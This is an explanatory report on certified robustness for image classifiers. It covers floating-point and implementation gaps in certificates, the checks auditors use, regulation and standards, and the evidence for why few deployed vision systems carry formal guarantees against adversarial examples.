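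PANDA's protection against rounding errors is only empirical. Zhong and colleagues tested it on images that CROWN had already certified, and it certified all of them. Rounding therefore lost no certificates in this test, but it could still create false ones among the images that CROWN rejects, which they didn't test. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved soundness and suggest adapting Azkaban's interval analysis.

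A sound proof in whole-number arithmetic doesn't automatically cover a model that runs in floating-point arithmetic. A supplier could avoid this problem by running the model in the same whole-number arithmetic as the proof. Whole-number addition gives the same result in any order, as long as the numbers don't exceed the storage limit.

### What else must match

An auditor has to compare the running system with the certified one at several points:

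| Difference | Does the old certificate hold? | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The system runs the base classifier once instead of taking a vote | No | Count forward passes per image |
| The random number generator is faulty | No | Inspect the seeds and look for repeated noise |
| Software resizes or compresses the image first | Only for changes made after that step | Compare the pixel values that reach each system |
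| The weights or arithmetic have lower precision | Not automatically | Certify the lower-precision model |
| The chip or library is different | Not strictly, but a wide margin usually protects the label | Recompute close decisions on a reference machine |
| The supplier has updated the weights | No | Compare cryptographic fingerprints of the weight files |

A small bug in the random number generator can inflate every radius. Suppose the software draws 100,000 noisy copies in 100 batches, and each batch starts from the same seed. The system has only 1,000 different copies. If the model gives them all the same label, the system reports a radius of 3.81σ, but the evidence supports only 2.46σ. Standard generators also use floating-point steps to produce Gaussian noise, so the noise isn't exactly Gaussian. Voráček and Hein give no example of an attack that exploits this, but their whole-number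 method avoids the problem.

The effect of resizing on the guarantee depends on the method. If software averages blocks of $k$ by $k$ pixels, the ℓ2 length of any change shrinks at least $k$-fold, so a radius of $R$ on the small image guarantees a radius of at least $kR$ on the original. If software keeps only one pixel from each block, an attacker can confine the change to those pixels, where resizing doesn't shrink it, so the guaranteed radius on the original is just $R$.

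Compression is harder to account for, because a tiny change can push a value across a rounding threshold. If compression typically shifts each value by two levels, it moves a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels by an ℓ2 distance of about 3, which is more than most certified radii. With smoothing, an operator can avoid this problem by adding the noise first and then compressing and resizing every noisy copy, which makes these steps part of the base classifier. This doesn't work for compression inside a camera that the operator doesn't control.

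Precision can change even if the weight file stays the same. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), a study of the protein-structure model AlphaFold 3, lists the default precision of 32-bit multiplication as 24 binary digits on an ordinary processor, 11 on graphics cards and 8 on Google's TPUs. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) compared processing an input alone with processing it in a batch of 16, using random matrices. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, the results typically differed by about 0.001.

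For a Lipschitz network, the auditor should recompute both the rounding allowance and the constant $L$ from the rounded weights. An error of $e = 0.01$ would reduce the radius in the earlier example from 0.283 to about 0.255. If rounding also raised each layer's constant from 1 to 1.002 in a 32-layer network, the product of the constants would be about 1.07, and the radius would fall by another 6%. Faults or attacks on memory can also change the stored weights. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) presents a method that either proves a low-precision network safe from such attacks or identifies the vulnerable weights.

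Repeating a prediction is a weak test of whether hardware affects it. In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) ran a simple linear classifier 1,000 times on the same input. The outputs covered less than a third of the range that other orders of addition could produce. Other programs running on the same GPU can also change the order of addition.

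Rechecking only the close decisions is more practical. For text classifiers, *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) used fixed reference conditions to recompute predictions with small margins. On held-out data, this recomputed 22% of requests and caught all 44 label disagreements. The same approach should work for image classifiers, though the share to recompute would differ.

After an update, the supplier needs new certificates, although votes from the old model can sometimes reduce the work. If the weights are secret, the auditor can't compare the weight files directly. PANDA's proofs include a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that reveals nothing about the weights and that the supplier can't later match to different weights. The auditor can use it to confirm that two certificates are for the same model. To confirm that this model also produces the live predictions, the auditor needs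 access to the running system or a separate proof for each prediction.

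## Why do so few deployed vision systems carry certificates?

The main reason seems to be that hardly anyone asks for certificates. The major laws and standards for vision systems don't require a formal robustness guarantee, and companies report few attacks that such a guarantee would have stopped. Most engineers surveyed had not tested their models against adversarial examples, so they never weighed the drawbacks of a certificate. Companies that build cars and aircraft probably know the methods better, and the limits of the certificates may matter more in their decisions.

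Nobody has counted how many deployed systems have certificates. Mangal and colleagues state that certified defences "are not widely adopted" but give no figure. No company seems to have publicly described a vision product that computes certificates in live use. Such products may still exist, because companies have little reason to publish their defences. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) likewise says that industry may have useful defences against attacks that copy a model through its public interface, even if those defences don't appear in academic papers.

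### What engineers report

The published surveys give no figures for certificates, but they show how rarely companies use any defence against adversarial examples. For *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers. Only one had tested a model for such attacks before release, and none monitored for them afterwards. None knew of or used a ready-made defence, although several said they would look for one in the software libraries or cloud services they already had. Such tools already existed, including IBM's free Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which offered randomised smoothing.

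Some of the interviewees misunderstood the threat. An attacker can often build adversarial examples just by sending inputs to a model and looking at the outputs. But one interviewee, whose company offered its models through a public interface, believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's internal systems to use them.

The interviews by Mink and colleagues are weak evidence about carmakers or aircraft manufacturers. The team recruited participants through a freelancing platform, and only two of the 21 listed images among the data they used.

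Earlier studies found a similar lack of preparation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reported on interviews with 28 organisations, most of which lacked the tools to protect their models. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, says that only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to building robust models. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), based on interviews with 15 practitioners from European start-ups, concluded that most didn't understand the subject well enough to secure a system in production.

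Attacks also seem to be rare, or at least rarely noticed. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, and about 17% said that somebody had got around one of their AI systems. Only three described anything like an adversarial example. In one case, job applicants gamed a recruitment system. In the other two, image-recognition errors led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths, but the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

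In the same survey, companies that had experienced an attack or expected one had more protective measures, such as fail-safe plans. Company size made no significant difference. This may be because incidents prompt companies to add defences, although companies with more safeguards may also be better at noticing attacks.

Most of this evidence is at least three years old. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer survey, in which concern about attacks was associated with a background in security rather than in machine learning. But the survey had only 12 participants, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference, so it adds little evidence about current practice.

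### Research on aircraft and medical images

Aviation comes closest to industrial use of certificates, because aircraft makers already have to justify safety-critical software in detail before it flies. In several projects, a network uses a camera image to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line. Boeing built a research network called TaxiNet for this task.

In 2021, Katz and colleagues at Stanford trained an image generator to produce the camera's view from any position on the runway, connected it to a small steering network, and used a verifier to calculate where the aircraft could end up. The result is more useful to an operator than a certificate for one image, because a wrong estimate may do no harm if the next one corrects it. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and a real camera may record something else. Mangal and colleagues cite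 analyses of such systems as evidence that a more robust vision network can make the whole system provably safer.

In 2024, engineers at Airbus and their research partners published a method that uses interval bounds to check networks that locate the runway during landing. It calculates a limit on how much a change to the picture can reduce the overlap between the network's box and the real runway. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had earlier studied visual landing guidance with Daedalean, a Swiss company, but that project focused on statistical guarantees about how well a network handles new pictures. None of these projects shows that a certified vision network is in commercial service.

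In medicine, researchers have applied smoothing with a diffusion denoiser to public collections of chest X-rays, skin lesions and colonoscopy images. Hospitals may have little reason to adopt it because, as Raff and colleagues point out, anyone who can secretly alter a scan could more easily alter the patient's written record. However, this argument applies only to outsiders. A clinic that wants to bill an insurer for unnecessary treatment already controls its own images, and a subtle change to a scan might be harder to detect than a false record.

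### What do laws and standards require?

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also explicitly requires their makers to take measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. It doesn't require or recommend a formal guarantee. A maker could present certified accuracy as evidence, but could also rely on attack tests, input checks or human review.

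These duties don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, including remote face recognition, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The deadline for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is August 2028. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments are more cosmetic than real and mainly bought time.

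Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars or aircraft even after those dates. They remain under their own safety laws, and the Act only obliges the European Commission to take the same requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

For the systems that Article 15 does cover, much depends on harmonised standards, which the European bodies CEN and CENELEC write. A maker that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The standards include drafts on robustness and cybersecurity. They were running late in 2025, which was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing the delay that year. The standards are voluntary, so one that recommended certificates wouldn't make them a legal requirement. But it could create demand for them, because most makers will probably take the easiest route to compliance. If the standards accept attack tests alone, makers will have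 little reason under the Act to go further.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving that a neural network is robust. It helps companies that have decided to seek a proof, but it doesn't require anyone to seek one.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It calls for a structured argument from the maker, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptably low. A certificate could be part of that evidence, but the document doesn't require one. It focuses on accidental failures, such as a network that performs badly in unusual conditions. The car industry has separate standards for deliberate attacks.

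EASA goes somewhat further in its 2024 guidance on machine learning that assists a human crew or works alongside one. It expects applicants to verify that a trained model is stable, so that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output, and that it still works in adverse conditions. EASA mentions formal methods as one possible way to show this, alongside testing. The manufacturer Collins Aerospace tried such methods in a joint study with EASA, but on a network that predicts how long a mechanical part will last, not on a vision model.

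The 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists randomised smoothing, formal verification and adversarial training as the three main kinds of defence against adversarial examples that have held up. It also warns that they reduce accuracy and require more computation. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance and doesn't specify which defence companies should use.

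### What operators rely on instead

Driverless-car companies rely heavily on statistics from the road. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026). This is strong evidence about ordinary driving, and no certificate could replace it, because a certificate doesn't establish that a label is correct or that the car responds sensibly to it.

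The cars' record over 270 million miles can't show how they would handle deliberate attacks, because it averages over the conditions they happened to meet, and an attacker would pick the conditions. If nobody attacked the cars, the record contains no information about attacks. Even if ten cars had passed a hostile sticker without crashing, the true chance of a crash could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. Cars in a fleet also tend to run the same software, so an attack that works on one may work on many on the same day, which can't be predicted from a past average.

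Redundant sensors offer some protection. Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A sticker that makes a vision model overlook a van doesn't hide the van from the lidar. A sticker that makes the model misread a speed-limit sign may still work, because the lidar can detect the sign but can't reliably read the number. A stored map can supply the usual limit, but not a temporary one at roadworks.

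Raff and colleagues recommend several defenses for online services. Requiring a credit card or an access key makes attacks riskier and easier to trace. Retraining the model every few months can defeat attacks designed for the old version. Simple hand-written rules can catch some errors before they do harm. These measures reduce the number of successful attacks, but none gives a guarantee for a particular image.

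They also suggest random audits, in which people carefully relabel a sample of the model's past inputs. Any successful attack in the sample would appear as an error, so the error rate gives an upper bound on the rate of successful attacks. But this bound can be high. If a model is 95% accurate, an audit of 1,000 images will find about 50 errors, and on that evidence attacks could account for up to about 6% of all images. To get a lower figure, auditors would have to work out what caused the errors.

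Official advice also favours monitoring. In June 2026, NIST called for a move from "one and done" security to continuous monitoring and updating. It based this on a proof by its researcher Apostol Vassilev, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), that no fixed set of guardrails on an AI system can withstand every adaptive malicious prompt. The proof doesn't contradict certificates for images, which cover only a limited set of changes. Many companies lack monitoring as well as certificates. None of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed watched for attacks.

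Human review is the other common safeguard. Radiologists usually check what the software finds, and EASA's guidance assumes a human crew. Review works only if people have time to look and can recognise the error.

### How common must attacks be to justify a certificate?

Raff and colleagues offer a simple way to judge whether a robust model is worth having. Suppose that an ordinary model has accuracy $A$, attackers alter a share $p$ of its inputs, and every attack on it succeeds. A robust model resists all attacks but loses accuracy $z$ on every kind of input. If all errors cost the same, the two models do equally well when

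$$z = Ap.$$

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model must stay above 94.05% accuracy to be the better choice. This calculation leaves out the cost of training the robust model, which would favor the ordinary one further. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models.

The same reasoning works for certified models with a small change. Let $B$ be the certified model's accuracy on unaltered images and $C$ its certified accuracy, and let an error from an attack cost $r$ times as much as an ordinary one. Assume the worst case for the certified model, that an attack succeeds on every image that isn't both correctly labelled and certified. The certified model then has the lower expected cost if

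$$r\,p\,C > (1-p)(A-B).$$

The left side is the harm from attacks that certificates prevent, and the right side is the harm from extra mistakes on ordinary images. These are the attack rates at which two of the best certified models would break even with an ordinary one:

| | Accuracy lost ($A-B$) | Certified accuracy ($C$) | Break-even attack rate if all errors cost the same | If an attack costs 100 times as much |
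|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, smoothing, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 5.8 points | 71.1% | 7.5% | 0.08% |
| CIFAR-10, SortNet, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 44.7 points | 40.4% | 53% | 1.1% |

If attacks do no more harm than other errors, certificates aren't worth the lost accuracy in either case. But a bank that checks identity photographs may lose far more to a fraudster than to an honest customer who has to try again. If it loses 100 times as much, smoothing would make up for its lost accuracy if attackers altered about one image in 1,200.

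This calculation favours certificates because it assumes that every attacker stays within the budget and compares the certified model with an undefended one. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a company could instead choose the best adversarially trained model, which beats SortNet by a wide margin on both unaltered and attacked images. Unless attack tests greatly overstate that model's accuracy on attacked images, it is the better choice at any attack rate.

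### Which explanation has the best evidence?

Lack of demand is the best-supported explanation. None of the rules requires a certificate, few companies report attacks, and in many of the companies that Mink and colleagues heard about, nobody was clearly responsible for defending the model. Lost accuracy and extra computation can't be the main reasons at such companies, because only one of the 21 interviewees had tested a model with a standard attack, which makes the model neither slower nor less accurate. Most of these companies had never considered the problem, let alone compared the options and rejected certificates.

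Immature tools are part of the explanation, but better software may not be enough. Practitioners told Mink and colleagues that they struggled to reproduce research papers and wanted defences they could import, but they didn't know about the tools that already existed. Formal proofs about ordinary software are still not mainstream either, although they have succeeded in selected projects. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025), which draws on interviews with 30 people who work with such proofs, attributes this partly to the amount of expertise they require. A company that wants to certify a vision model faces the same shortage of experts and, as Cullen and colleagues complain, has no clear criteria for choosing among certification methods.

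Another well-supported explanation is that the attacks studied in research don't match the threats that deployed systems face. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both submit inputs and see the model itself, which the strongest attacks require. For attacks that don't require seeing the model, 34.6% reported that outsiders had the necessary access. Only two of the 11 such attacks the survey compared against worked with fewer than 100 queries. Yet 36.5% of the practitioners allowed outsiders no queries, and about 16% allowed fewer than 100.

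A certificate still holds against these weaker attackers, but the operator then accepts the drawbacks of more protection than it needs. The survey may also understate the danger to cameras, because anyone can put something in front of a car without having access to its computer.

Certificates don't cover some real attacks. Mink and colleagues mention criminals who got past facial recognition to impersonate victims in financial systems. According to ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems, the attackers turned photographs into videos and fed them to the software in place of the live camera picture. A certificate wouldn't have helped, because the software correctly recognised the victim's face. The company needed a better check that a live person was in front of the camera.

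Raff and colleagues looked at eight widely cited attacks and judged that robust models were most useful when thieves have already stolen the model or its data, or when the company ships the model inside a product that customers can take apart. Many vision systems are in the second group, including those in cars, phones and door cameras. The general advice that most companies don't need robust models is therefore less convincing for vision than for sales forecasting, for example. The advice also depends on attack rates that Raff and colleagues based on their own judgement rather than measurements.

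Lost accuracy probably matters most to companies that have studied the options. Mink and colleagues interviewed an economic forecaster who said that a bank would not accept lower accuracy because it would lose money. Another interviewee thought that customers would accept lower accuracy if an attack could bring down the whole project. Both answers fit the break-even calculation, which depends on how often attacks happen and how much each one costs.

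The explanation with the least direct evidence is that certified defences are too slow or expensive to run. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* lists added delay and expense among the reasons why companies leave defences unused, but it doesn't measure how often these are the deciding factors. Full smoothing takes too much computation for live video, but that can't explain why slower systems, such as identity checks on uploaded photographs, also lack certificates. There is also no public sign that companies use Lipschitz networks, which don't need sampling.
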